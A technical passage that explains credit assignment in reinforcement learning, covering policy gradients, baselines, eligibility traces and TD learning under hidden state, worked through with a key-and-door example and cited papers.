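Demski presents the claim as conjecture. It is most convincing for a single piece of feedback that an agent receives while it is still acting. If one can run a whole strategy for a fixed period and add up its rewards, one can compare strategies without crediting any single action. Evolution works this way, because a genome's score is its reproductive success. Demski also accepts that policy gradients reduce the gap by averaging, though the estimates are noisy and the agent must meet similar situations repeatedly.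 Demski further claims that an agent must learn to predict before it can learn to act, but this is separate from the gap.

### The flip-flop experiment

An experiment from 1990 shows how the missing alternatives can hinder learning. Williams and Zipser had trained a network on a task with a teacher in 1989, and Schmidhuber took the same task and removed the teacher. Josef Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, ran the experiment with Klaus Bergner. *Implementierung und Anwendung eines ‘neuronalen’ Echtzeit-Lernalgorithmus für reaktive Umgebungen* (Hochreiter, 1990) describes it in detail.

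At each step the network receives one of three signals, a, b or c, at random. It should output 1 at the first b after an a, and 0 at all other times. Any number of c's may come in between, so the network has to remember the a. The correct output is 1 at one step in six.

In the supervised version, a teacher gave the correct output at every step. In Schmidhuber's version, the network, called the controller, received only a "pain" signal equal to half the difference between its output and the correct one. A second network, the model, learned to predict the pain from the signals and the controller's output. Backpropagation from the predicted pain through the model into the controller then changed the controller's parameters to reduce the pain.

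Schmidhuber reports that 20 of 30 runs reached an acceptable solution in fewer than 1,000,000 steps. Hochreiter reports similar figures for a model with three hidden units (internal units between input and output), with 34 of 50 runs succeeding after 350,000 to 1,000,000 steps. Many of the failed runs came close. One common fault was to output 0 whenever a c came just before a b, which is right at 17 of every 18 steps and so leaves little pain to learn from.

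Schmidhuber writes that the supervised version takes much less time, but he gives no figure. His explanation is that a teacher gives the controller its gradient, while in reinforcement learning "the gradient has to be discovered by the system".

The set-up makes it fairly clear that the controller had to discover what other outputs would have scored. The pain followed each output immediately, so the controller didn't need to work out which output had caused it. The signals were random, so its outputs didn't affect which signals came next.

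Anyone who knew the pain formula could have worked out the label, or correct output, from the system's output and the pain, except when the output was exactly 0.5. For example, if the output is 0.3 and the pain is 0.15, the correct output must be 0, because a correct output of 1 would have given a pain of 0.35. But the system didn't have the formula, and Hochreiter notes that the model had to learn how to calculate the error as well as the task itself.

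When he trained the model first, for 150,000 steps, it was good enough in 6 of 10 cases to lead any controller to the solution. The controller then needed only 15,000 to 25,000 examples. Training the model took most of the time, as one would expect from Schmidhuber's explanation.

Self-generated data caused trouble when the two networks learned together. If the controller kept giving the same wrong output, the model got no examples of other outputs and couldn't predict how they would score. Adding randomness to the controller's output helped in many runs.

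A modern reimplementation, cybertronai's *flip-flop*, solved a variant of the task from all ten random starting points it tried, and a run takes about five seconds on a laptop. It uses a better optimiser and trains the model on random outputs, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from 1990, but they suggest that much of the slowness then came from the training methods of the time. The project also plots the trained model's predicted pain for every possible output. The curve is bowl-shaped and lowest at the correct output, so the model has learned the information a label would have supplied.

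### Cases in between

Some kinds of learning have only one or two of the three difficulties.

| Setting | Which action mattered | Results of untried actions | Do the learner's actions affect its data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Known | Known | No |
| Contextual bandit | Known | Unknown | Only which results it sees |
| Differentiable simulator | Can be calculated | Can be calculated for small changes | Yes |
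| Imitation of recorded experts | Known, by the expert's standard | Known, by the expert's standard | Not during training |
| On-policy distillation | Known, by the teacher's standard | Available from the teacher | Yes |
| Predicting actions from returns | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if it collects new episodes |
| Reinforcement with one late reward | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, chooses one action and gets a reward at once. Its choice doesn't affect the next situation. For example, a news site chooses one of ten articles for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks. The site can credit a click to the article it showed, but it has no record of whether that visitor would have clicked on any of the other nine.

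Language-model training often takes this form. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training models to grade text, notes that the reward usually arrives only after the model has written its whole answer, so researchers commonly treat the answer as one action. There is then no question of which action earned the reward, but there are far more possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and training tries only a handful. The update also still has to change the probability of each token, and it gives all of them the same reward.

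A differentiable simulator is a program that contains the environment's rules as equations whose derivatives can be calculated. With a simulator like this for the heated room, an agent could calculate how much a unit of heat at step 1 adds to the final warmth. Schmidhuber tried this with a pole balanced on a moving cart, using the known equations of motion in place of a learned model. The controller received positions but not speeds, so part of the state was hidden. Before training, it kept the pole up for about 25 steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps, though it never learned to balance the pole indefinitely.

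However, derivatives describe only small changes, and an agent either has the key or doesn't. Schmidhuber also warned that following gradients through time becomes impractical when there is a long delay between an action and its consequences.

Labelling also requires someone who knows the correct output. Hochreiter lists chess, draughts and robot control among the tasks where people often don't know it. Recordings of an expert can replace these labels. The learner treats each of the expert's actions as the correct output for that situation, which reduces the task to supervised learning.

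But learning from an expert's recorded actions replaces the question of what earned the reward with the question of what the expert did. If an expert always takes the key and always turns left, a learner will copy the left turns as carefully as it copies taking the key. Once the learner acts for itself, one mistake can also put it in a situation that the recordings don't cover.

On-policy distillation addresses that last weakness. The learner, a language model, writes its own answer, and a stronger model provides a training signal at every token, so the learner gets corrections in the situations it actually reaches. An answer of N tokens yields N signals, but *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that this count can greatly overstate what the learner gains. Signals at different points in an answer may change the parameters in nearly the same way, and some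 changes may fit only the peculiarities of a single answer.

An agent can also use its own past as labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) makes the reward an input to the network instead of something to predict. The network receives an observation and a command, such as "get a return of 1 within ten steps", and learns by supervised learning to output an action. In the simplest case, the network trains on the agent's past episodes, with the return the agent got as the command and the action it took as the label.

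This works well in the key-and-door example. Every rewarded episode includes taking the key, so a network trained on enough random episodes and given the command "return 1" will take the key every time and turn either way. Training does not require tracing the reward back to an action in any single episode.

Imitating successful actions works less well when chance affects the reward. Suppose action X succeeds 90% of the time and action Y 60%, and the agent has tried them equally often. Then X accounts for 60% of the successes. A network that imitates those successes will choose X only 60% of the time and succeed 78% of the time, although always choosing X would succeed 90% of the time. Each label is an action that preceded a success, which is not necessarily the correct action.

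### Next words and final scores

A language model first learns to predict the next token in existing text, which is supervised learning with a label at every position. Later training may give it one score for a whole answer. Several recent estimates compare how many bits of information each method supplies. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

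With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a label can supply up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits to a learner that considers all tokens equally likely, but only one bit to a learner that already gave the correct token a probability of ½. A pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit for the entire answer. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that reinforcement learning takes in about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning when answers run to thousands of tokens.

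The totals are small for such large models. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per attempt, that comes to 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. By the same method, the company counts 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, for the 5.3 million training episodes of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model.

Even these figures are upper limits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the useful information from k attempts at one problem at k × H(R), where H(R) is the uncertainty of the reward. This is one bit per attempt when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate, 0.08 bits at 1%, and zero if the model never succeeds.

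The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tests the basic idea with 60 training runs on a small task, memorising a random number between 1 and N. When N is 1,024, a single label supplies all ten bits needed to identify the number. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs about 512 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one. In the training runs, the supervised learners needed far fewer examples than the reinforcement learners, as the theory predicts.

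But a bit of information is only useful if it concerns the task. In the key-and-door example, an expert who always turns left supplies nine bits in the first episode, but only the one about the key affects the reward. The reward also supplies one bit at first, and that bit is entirely about what earns the reward, but the agent needs several episodes to find out which choice it concerns.

Morris and colleagues make the same argument about language models. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so a supervised learner has to store both the useful and the incidental ones. When a model makes many scored attempts, useful features are associated with high scores, while incidental features appear equally with high and low scores, so their effects cancel out.

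Researchers tested this by keeping a model's 7.6 billion parameters fixed and training only a tiny add-on. Before this training, the model solved 76% of a set of school maths problems.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The results fit the argument, but the comparison doesn't test the kind of feedback alone. The supervised learner trained on solutions from a dataset, while the other trained on its own attempts, so the source of the text also differed. The baseline, and therefore the size of both gains, is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on the same test, using figures from a different group.

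*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that a final score supplies very few bits, but describes those bits as "all signal" because they measure the thing one wants to improve. It adds that learning from so few bits works only when the model is already close to success. Next-token training must first supply language and general knowledge, after which a few such bits can produce large gains.

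"All signal" is too strong a description of a single answer, because a correct answer may contain a useless detour that the score also rewards. The signal therefore emerges only over many answers. The post concedes in a footnote that the signal may vary a great deal.

The post also notes that training a model on its own successful answers, with a label at every token, works less well than policy gradients, even though it seems to supply far more bits of information. The post attributes this to policy gradients having a better objective. That can't explain the difference when rewards are 0 and 1, because the plainest policy-gradient update is then a supervised update on the model's successes.

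Morris and colleagues' way of counting resolves much of the puzzle. The model wrote the answers itself, so the only useful information it gets from them is that they succeeded. Both methods then provide about the same few bits. Any remaining advantage must come from something else, such as writing new answers after every update or also learning from failures. Thinking Machines learns from failures by subtracting the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward, which makes a failed attempt's actions less probable if other attempts succeeded.

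### If nothing were hidden

Supervised learning can involve hidden facts too. Whether a newsletter is spam may depend on whether the recipient signed up for it, which the text doesn't show. Two identical messages can then have different labels, and the filter can only learn how often each label occurs for that text. This makes the filter less accurate, but each label still belongs to one message, and backpropagation works as before.

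Conversely, an agent can observe the whole state and still be unable to tell which action mattered. This happens when a language model solves a maths problem on its own. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning unrelated to the company's article, describes the state as the prompt and all the tokens so far. Each new token is added to the end, so no part of the state is hidden and the effect of each action on it is exactly predictable. But the reward usually comes only at the end, and a correct answer doesn't show which of a thousand tokens made it correct.

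An agent may not know which action earned a reward even when no state is hidden. Hidden state makes that action much harder to identify, because the agent can no longer split a question about many steps into questions about single steps.

Even an agent that could see the full state would not see the results of actions it didn't take. A news site could know everything about a visitor and still not know what would have happened if it had shown another article. Hidden state matters here mainly because it makes it harder to return to the same situation and try something else. A language model can go back to the middle of its solution, where the state is just text, and try a different continuation. An agent working on a live server can repeat the same commands, but it can't be sure the server is in the same condition as before.

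An agent that acts generates its own data, even when nothing is hidden from it. A chess-playing agent sees the whole board, but its opening moves still determine which positions it learns from.

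## How can an agent learn without tracing the reward?

An agent can learn from rewards without knowing which action earned them. The simplest policy-gradient update reinforces all nine choices in a rewarded key-and-door episode, including those that had no effect on the reward. But left and right turns are followed by the same return on average, so the changes favouring each cancel out. Taking the key brings more reward than leaving it, so the changes add up in favour of taking it.

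Williams (1992) named this family of methods REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He proved that if all parameters share one step size α, the average update is exactly α∇J(θ), the step an agent that knew the gradient would take.

### The policy gradient, line by line

Let τ stand for everything that happens in one episode, including the hidden states. The environment draws a first state and an observation, the agent draws an action, the environment draws a reward and the next state, and so on. The probability of the whole episode is the product of these draws:

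P(τ) = P(s₁) × P(o₁ | s₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × P(s₂, r₁ | s₁, a₁) × P(o₂ | s₂) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σₜ log P(oₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Now differentiate with respect to the policy's parameters θ. The first three terms describe the environment and don't contain θ, so their derivatives are zero. Only the policy's own term remains:

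∇log P(τ) = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The expected return J(θ) is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its return G(τ). The parameters affect how likely an episode is, but not the return it brings once it has happened. So

∇J = Σ G(τ) ∇P(τ)

= Σ P(τ) G(τ) × ∇P(τ) / P(τ)

= Σ P(τ) G(τ) ∇log P(τ)

= E[ G(τ) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The second line multiplies and divides by P(τ). The third uses the rule that the derivative of log P(τ) is the derivative of P(τ) divided by P(τ). The last line is an average over episodes, which the agent can estimate by acting, recording the return and multiplying it by a sum it can calculate from its own network.

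Baxter and Bartlett, in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001), trace this technique, the likelihood-ratio method, to work from the 1960s. Williams derived the same update differently, by treating an episode of k steps as a single pass through k copies of the network, one for each step.

We can check this with the key-and-door example. Each of the nine choices has its own parameter z, called a logit, which sets the probability p of one option by the same formula as in the email filter. The derivative of the log-probability is then 1 − p if the agent chose that option and −p if it chose the other. At first p is ½, so the derivative is +½ or −½. For the key's logit, the half of episodes in which the agent takes the key earn a reward of 1 and contribute 1 × ½, while the other half earn nothing and contribute 0, so the average is 0.25. This matches the exact derivative, because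 J is the probability p of taking the key, and its derivative p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is ½.

### Why hidden state doesn't spoil it

The direct trace through the environment failed because every factor in it was a derivative of the environment's rules. The policy gradient contains no such derivative. The environment affects the result only through the returns and how often each kind of episode occurs, and the agent samples both by acting. The agent doesn't need to know the hidden states or even how many there are. The reward can also jump from 0 to 1, as it does with the key, because the policy gradient differentiates the action's probability, which changes smoothly.

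The derivation requires π(aₜ | hₜ) to be the probability with which the actor chose aₜ. Its first line fails if the log comes from an actor whose choice also depended on information that the recorded history h leaves out.

If the policy depends only on the current observation, π(aₜ | oₜ) replaces π(aₜ | hₜ) and every step of the derivation still holds. However, the gradient now leads towards the best nearby policy among those without memory, and a policy with memory might do far better.

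Lacking memory is no handicap in the key-and-door example, because the one choice that matters comes before there is anything to remember. *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State* (Hasinoff, 2003) gives an example where it is a handicap. Two states look identical to the agent. In one, action A earns 1 and leads to the other state, while action B loses 1 and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the roles are reversed. An agent that always chooses A earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 at every step, while an agent that tosses a fair coin breaks even on average.

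The long-run average reward in this example is −(2p − 1)², where p is the probability of choosing A. This average is highest at p = ½, so gradient ascent ends with the agent choosing its action by coin toss, which is the best an agent without memory can do. An agent that remembered its last action and reward could alternate correctly and earn 1 at nearly every step.

In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan proved a related result for a different algorithm, which estimates the value of each action after each observation and shifts the policy slightly towards the better ones. If every state is reachable, the algorithm converges to a local maximum among random memoryless policies, which is a policy that no small change improves but that may be much worse than the best one. Hasinoff notes that finding the best memoryless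 policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### Earlier rewards and baselines

So far the update multiplies every action by the whole return, including rewards that arrived before the agent acted. These can go. Consider the moment just before the action at step t, with everything up to then already settled. The average of ∇log π over the actions the agent might choose is

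Σₐ π(a | hₜ) ∇log π(a | hₜ) = Σₐ ∇π(a | hₜ) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the possible actions always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. Multiplying this sum by any number fixed before the action still gives 0. An earlier reward is such a number, so it adds noise to the update for a later action but doesn't change the update on average.

Suppose the door stood at step 5, with five turns after it. Those turns could not have affected the reward, so an agent that drops them has only three idle turns left to consider.

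The same argument lets the agent subtract a number b from the return, called a baseline. With γ = 1 the update becomes

∇J = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(hₜ)) ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The baseline can depend on anything that happened before the action, but not on the action itself. If it always equaled the return the agent was about to get, for example, every update would be zero.

A baseline leaves the average update unchanged but can greatly change individual updates. For example, suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between an option that always earns 11 and one that always earns 10. Without a baseline, choosing the better option moves the logit by 5.5 towards that option, and choosing the worse one moves it by 5 towards the worse one. The average update is the correct 0.25 towards the better option, but half of all updates are large steps in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 10.5, either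 choice moves the logit by 0.25 towards the better option.

If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, each choice makes itself more likely to be repeated, so early luck can decide the outcome. Williams warns that the agent may settle permanently on the worse option. He recommends a running average of past rewards as the baseline. This average does not quite minimise the noise, but in simulations that Williams cites, the baseline that does brought only a slight improvement.

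### The price in episodes

We can measure how noisy the estimate is in the key-and-door example, where the average update is 0.25 for the key and 0 for each of the eight idle turns. The squared length of this average, which engineers would call the signal power, is 0.25² = 0.0625.

The noise power is the average squared distance between one episode's update and the average update. An idle turn's logit moves by +½ or −½ in the half of episodes that are rewarded and does not change in the rest, so its variance is ½ × ¼ = 0.125. Eight idle turns contribute 1.0. The key's component is ½ in half the episodes and 0 in the other half, so its variance adds 0.0625.

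The total noise power is 1.0625, or 17 times the signal power. Averaging over N independent episodes divides the noise power by N, so the agent needs 17 episodes to make the two equal. Even then, the averaged update typically points about 45 degrees away from the true gradient.

With a baseline of 0.5, the key's component is 0.25 in every episode, because it is ½ × ½ if the agent takes the key and (−½) × (−½) if the agent leaves it. Failed episodes now contribute as much to learning as successful ones. Each idle turn's component is ±¼, so the eight together have a noise power of 0.5, which is 8 times the signal power.

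| Idle choices | Episodes with no baseline | Episodes with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 8 |
| 100 | 201 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1,000 |
| n | 2n + 1 | n |

The number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of idle choices in each one, and each episode gets longer. With the baseline, the agent makes 72 choices in total when each episode has 8 idle choices, and about a million when each has 1,000. Williams found episodic REINFORCE especially slow in simulations and wasn't surprised, since it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

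The example is easier than most real tasks because each choice has its own parameter. The noise only pushes the agent towards left or right turns that make no difference, and the key's logit never moves the wrong way. In a neural network, the choices share parameters. Suppose all nine choices depended on a single logit, and raising it made the agent more likely both to take the key and to turn left. The noise from the turns would then affect that logit, which would move the wrong way in the 36% of rewarded episodes with three or fewer left turns.

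Learning is harder when the agent starts from a worse policy. An agent that at first takes the key only 1% of the time needs about 300 episodes, and the baseline hardly helps because the problem is now that rewards are rare.

From step 2 on, a baseline that used the history could in principle predict the return exactly, because the history shows whether the agent took the key. Gₜ − b would then be 0 at every idle turn, which would remove all the noise, and a single episode would give the exact gradient. A baseline that used only the step number would predict ½ throughout, and the agent would need 8 episodes. But unless someone supplies the history-based baseline, the agent has to learn it. To do that, the agent must first discover that the reward depends on what it did at step 1, which is the original problem in the form of a prediction task.

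### Learning without episodes

The derivation assumed an episode with an end. An agent that runs continuously never reaches the point where it can add up the return.

Part of the difficulty is only bookkeeping. Instead of looking forward from each action to its later rewards, the agent can look back from each reward to its earlier actions. It keeps a running total of its log-probability gradients, called an eligibility trace:

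zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Whenever a reward arrives, the agent adds rₜzₜ to its estimate. Over a complete episode, this gives the same sum as before, added in a different order. The agent stores only one number per parameter for the trace, however long the episode lasts, and resets the trace to zero when the episode ends.

Without episodes, there is no obvious time to reset the trace. It keeps growing, so the agent credits each reward to more and more old actions, and the noise grows without limit. Earlier methods reset the trace whenever the environment returned to some chosen state. Baxter and Bartlett point out that this may take a very long time in a large environment, and that an agent that can't see the state may not know when the environment has returned to it.

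Their algorithm, GPOMDP, lets the trace fade instead:

zₜ = βzₜ₋₁ + ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ)

The decay parameter β lies between 0 and 1, and an action taken k steps ago has a weight of βᵏ. The average of rₜzₜ over a long run approximates the gradient of the long-run average reward per step. The agent maximises this average reward instead of the return.

Fading introduces bias, an error that more data doesn't remove. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 at once and −2 ten steps later, a net loss of 1. With β = 0.9, the action gets a credit of 1 − 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ +0.30, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. With β = 0.95, it gets about −0.20, which has the right sign. The right sign may be enough, because small steps still improve the policy as long as the gradient estimate lies within 90 degrees of the true gradient.

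How close β must be to 1 depends on how quickly the environment forgets. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, a shorter paper by Baxter and Bartlett that went online in 2025, about 25 years after they introduced the algorithm, has the simplest form of the bound:

bias ≤ C × τ* × (1 − β)

C is a constant for the problem, and τ* is the mixing time. When the same policy runs from two different starting states, the probabilities of being in each state after t steps can differ between the two runs. The mixing time is the first t at which they differ by a total of no more than 1/e, or about 0.37, for every pair of starting states. The bias is small when 1/(1 − β), roughly the number of steps the trace covers, is large compared with the mixing time.

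But a longer memory also collects more noise. The variance grows as 1/(1 − β)², so moving β from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the bound on the bias to a tenth and raises the variance about a hundredfold.

Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001), measured the trade-off on a three-state problem small enough for them to calculate the true gradient. Each action mostly affects the next state. Even β = 0, which credits only the latest action, gave an error of 7.7% in the size of the gradient and no detectable error in its direction. In a harder task, a small neural network pushed a puck towards a target, and short-sighted control made the puck overshoot. For this task, the researchers chose β = 0.95 and used a million steps for each main gradient estimate.

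They also describe a way to fit tasks with episodes into this scheme by joining the episodes end to end, with a reset in between. If we do this for the key and the door with β = 0.9, the key choice gets a weight of 0.39 and the idle turn just before the door gets 0.9, the same as under a discount factor of 0.9. The idle turns still contribute zero on average, so the estimate points in the right direction. But the signal has shrunk much more than the noise from the latest turns.

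### Does learning to act need a predictor?

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski claims that an agent must learn to predict before it can learn to act, which started a dispute. Demski argues that methods described as needing no model of the world use one implicitly. A simulator that the agent can run thousands of times is a model, and so is the assumption that an episode's rewards depend only on actions in that episode.

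A commenter answered that policy gradients seem to be a counterexample. REINFORCE has only one learner and works without a predictor, although adding one can make it faster.

Demski then added the concession about averaging to the post. The agent doesn't need to know whether a reward counts as good, just as a company that can't judge its chief executive can pay them a fixed share of the profit. But Demski suspected another hidden assumption, ergodicity, which here means that the environment keeps returning to the same situations. Demski wrote that in the real world, such a return could take until the heat death of the universe.

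The commenter is right on the first point. A predictor is not necessary, because nothing in the derivation predicts a reward, an observation or a state, and the baseline can be zero. A predictor can still help a great deal. In the key-and-door example, the simplest one, a constant guess of ½, reduces the number of episodes needed from 17 to 8, and a perfect one reduces it to 1.

The harm from a bad prediction also depends on how the agent uses it. A bad prediction used as a baseline adds noise but no bias. It can do more harm when the agent picks whichever action leads to the highest predicted value. Baxter and Bartlett cite a result for agents that see the full state: if the predictions are off by at most ε and the discount factor is γ, the resulting policy's value can fall short of the best by 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 can lead to a shortfall of 1.98. This was one of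 their reasons for improving the policy directly.

Whether an agent needs situations to repeat depends on whether its experience is divided into episodes. If it is, the episodes must start from the same distribution, but no particular history has to recur, because each update is correct on average even if its history is unique. In the key-and-door example, 17 episodes are enough to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, so most of the 512 possible histories never occur.

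Demski's suspicion is better founded for an agent that learns over one continuous run. Baxter and Bartlett assume that, under each setting of the parameters, the environment has a single long-run pattern of states regardless of where it starts. This assumption rules out irreversible mistakes. If an agent burns down the only door, it gets one sample of the consequences, and later experience can't average out the noise in that sample.

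The requirement in the heat-death argument is too strict. Baxter and Bartlett's bound involves the mixing time, which is always shorter than the time needed to return to a particular state, and often much shorter. The bound also gives a sufficient condition for a good estimate, not a necessary one. When the key-and-door episodes run end to end, the step counter's value always depends on where it started, so by the formal definition the environment never mixes. GPOMDP's estimate still points in exactly the right direction on average for any β above zero, because the key's effect on rewards ends at the door. The quality of the estimate depends on how long an action keeps affecting rewards, so other effects of the past can last far longer without harming it.

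Baxter and Bartlett show that it doesn't quite work to treat the fading trace as a preference for earlier rewards instead of an assumption. Averaged over the states that a policy visits in the long run, the expected discounted reward is the average reward divided by 1 − β, so the two have gradients in the same direction. The fading estimate generally points in a different direction because it leaves out how a policy change shifts the share of time that the agent spends in each state.

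### Scoring whole policies

Another way to avoid tracing rewards is to compare whole policies by their total reward, without crediting single actions, much as evolution selects among whole genomes. Demski recounts how the choice between the two approaches split an early field of AI. In the 1970s John Holland began work on classifier systems, which are programs made of many small rules. In his version, each rule earned credit separately. A rule that produced a good result received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Parasitic rules undermined this scheme by activating useful rules and accumulating credit while contributing nothing. A rival group, known as the Pittsburgh school, gave up on crediting individual rules and instead evolved whole sets of them, which succeeded or failed together.

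Whole-policy search still requires knowing which rewards belong to which policy. If one policy ruins the environment just before its trial ends, the next policy is blamed for the low rewards that follow. *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, a theoretical method by Glasmachers and Schmidhuber that Demski discusses, tries every policy a computer could run, in longer and longer trials, so that the effects of earlier trials matter less and less. It assumes that the environment keeps returning to the same states. An earlier scheme of Schmidhuber's avoids that assumption by letting the policy choose when it is evaluated. If the average reward since a change is worse than the lifetime average, the agent undoes the change. Demski's counterexample is an environment whose rewards fall steadily whatever the agent does. The agent then undoes every change and never learns.

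An agent can compare whole policies in a few episodes if there are few parameters and no chance is involved. In the key-and-door example, it could fix all nine choices, run one episode, and then run nine more with a different choice reversed in each. Only the reversal at step 1 would change the reward, so ten episodes would be enough to show that the reward depends on the key. But the number of comparisons grows with the number of parameters, and a network with a million parameters would need a million comparisons for one gradient. Baxter and Bartlett call the approach prohibitively inefficient for most problems. A policy-gradient method instead gets a noisy estimate of all million entries of the gradient from every episode.

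## What goes wrong when the state is hidden, and how far does memory help?

An agent can learn with a policy gradient when the state is hidden, but the gradient estimates are noisy, and a good prediction of the return would remove much of the noise. Agents often learn such predictions by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains a critic to match the next reward plus its own prediction one step later. If the agent can't see the state, the critic may settle on wrong values that more data won't correct.

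### TD learning with the key and the door

The simplest version, TD(0), adjusts the predicted value V of an observation after every step:

V(oₜ) ← V(oₜ) + α [rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)]

The target is rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁), so the agent can learn after each step instead of waiting for the episode to end. It can also learn the value of an action by moving Q(oₜ, aₜ) towards that target. A Monte Carlo estimate averages the complete returns that followed each observation or action, without using predictions.

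Suppose the agent in the key-and-door example chooses at random whether to take the key. It gets the reward on half of its visits to the door, so V(step 10) is ½. Step 9 earns nothing and always leads to step 10, so its value is also ½. The same holds for each earlier step back to step 2. Taking the key and leaving it both earn nothing immediately and lead to "step 2", so TD(0) gives them the same value.

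| Method | Value of taking the key | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 1 | 0 |
| TD(0), agent sees only the step number | ½ | ½ |
| TD(0), agent also sees whether it has the key | 1 | 0 |

A critic that can't see whether the agent has the key does no harm as a baseline, but many agents save time by also using its prediction in place of the rest of the return. If the agent takes the key half the time, the credit for taking it is 0 + ½ − ½ = 0, so the agent never learns to take it. An agent that took the key nine times out of ten would value both actions at 0.9 and still learn no preference.

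TD(λ) is a compromise between the two methods. It averages targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0), and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo estimate. In the example, the value of taking the key exceeds the value of leaving it by λ⁹, which is 0.002 for λ = 0.5, 0.39 for λ = 0.9 and 0.91 for λ = 0.99.

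### Where the estimates end up

In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what TD(0) converges to when the state is hidden. They assume a fixed policy, an environment that keeps returning to all its states, and step sizes that shrink suitably. The predictions then converge to the solution of

V(o) = Σₛ P(s | o) × [R(s) + γ Σₒ′ P(o′ | s) V(o′)]

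whereas the correct value of an observation is

v(o) = Σₛ P(s | o) × v(s)

Here P(s | o) is the long-run share of visits to observation o in which the hidden state is s, and R(s) is the average immediate reward in s. Both formulas average over the hidden states, but the first goes only one step, to the next observation o′, and then uses that observation's average value. This discards anything else the hidden state implied about the future.

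Singh and his co-authors illustrate this with an example from Richard Sutton that has six states and five observations. Two equally common observations, X and Y, both lead to a third, W. When the agent leaves W, it always gets a payoff of 2 if it came from X and nothing if it came from Y. W is therefore worth 1 on average, so TD(0) gives X and Y the same value, γ. Their correct values are 2γ and 0.

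Q-learning has a further problem. It tries to learn the value of acting as well as possible from now on, so its target, rₜ + γ max Q(oₜ₊₁, a), uses the best next action. In an MDP, it learns the right values under any policy that keeps trying every action. Singh and colleagues show that this fails when the state is hidden, because the policy affects which hidden states lie behind an observation. In the key-and-door example, an agent that takes the key 30% of the time while exploring learns a value of 0.3 for every action, and one that takes it 80% of the time learns 0.8.

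Of the conventional methods, *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling) favours one that learns the value of the policy the agent is following and uses a large λ, which makes it close to Monte Carlo.

### What one hidden fact can cost

Even perfect value estimates wouldn't help an agent that must always do the same thing in situations that look the same. Singh and colleagues prove this using the two-state example described earlier, with rewards of R and −R instead of 1 and −1.

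An agent that sees the state earns R at every step, for a return of R/(1 − γ). An agent that always picks the same action can at best earn R once and then lose R forever, for a return of R − γR/(1 − γ). The difference is 2γR/(1 − γ), and it can be as large as one likes, since R can be any size. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 the returns are:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 |
| Alternates between the two actions | 8 at worst |
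| Tosses a fair coin | 0 |
| Always picks the same action | −8 at best |

The coin toss beats the best fixed rule whenever γ is above ½.

Hidden state also makes it unclear which policy is best. In an MDP, one policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues describe a task in which two observations lead to the same junction. One action there gives a reward of 100 to an agent that came from the first observation and -100 to an agent that came from the second, and the other action does the reverse. Any policy change that raises the value of one starting point therefore lowers the value of the other. They recommend maximising the average reward per step, which gives every policy a single score.

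In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, John Williams (not the Williams who introduced REINFORCE) and Singh measured how much randomness helps in practice. In one test, the agent moved through a small grid, sensing only the walls to its east and west and whether it had reached the goal or a penalty square. The best fixed rule without memory earned 0.024 per step. A learned random policy roughly doubled that to 0.047, but another group's method with memory earned considerably more, 0.12. In a second test, which assigned jobs to servers whose queues were hidden, the learned random policy placed 95% of jobs, compared with 87% for the best fixed rule.

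### Detecting hidden state

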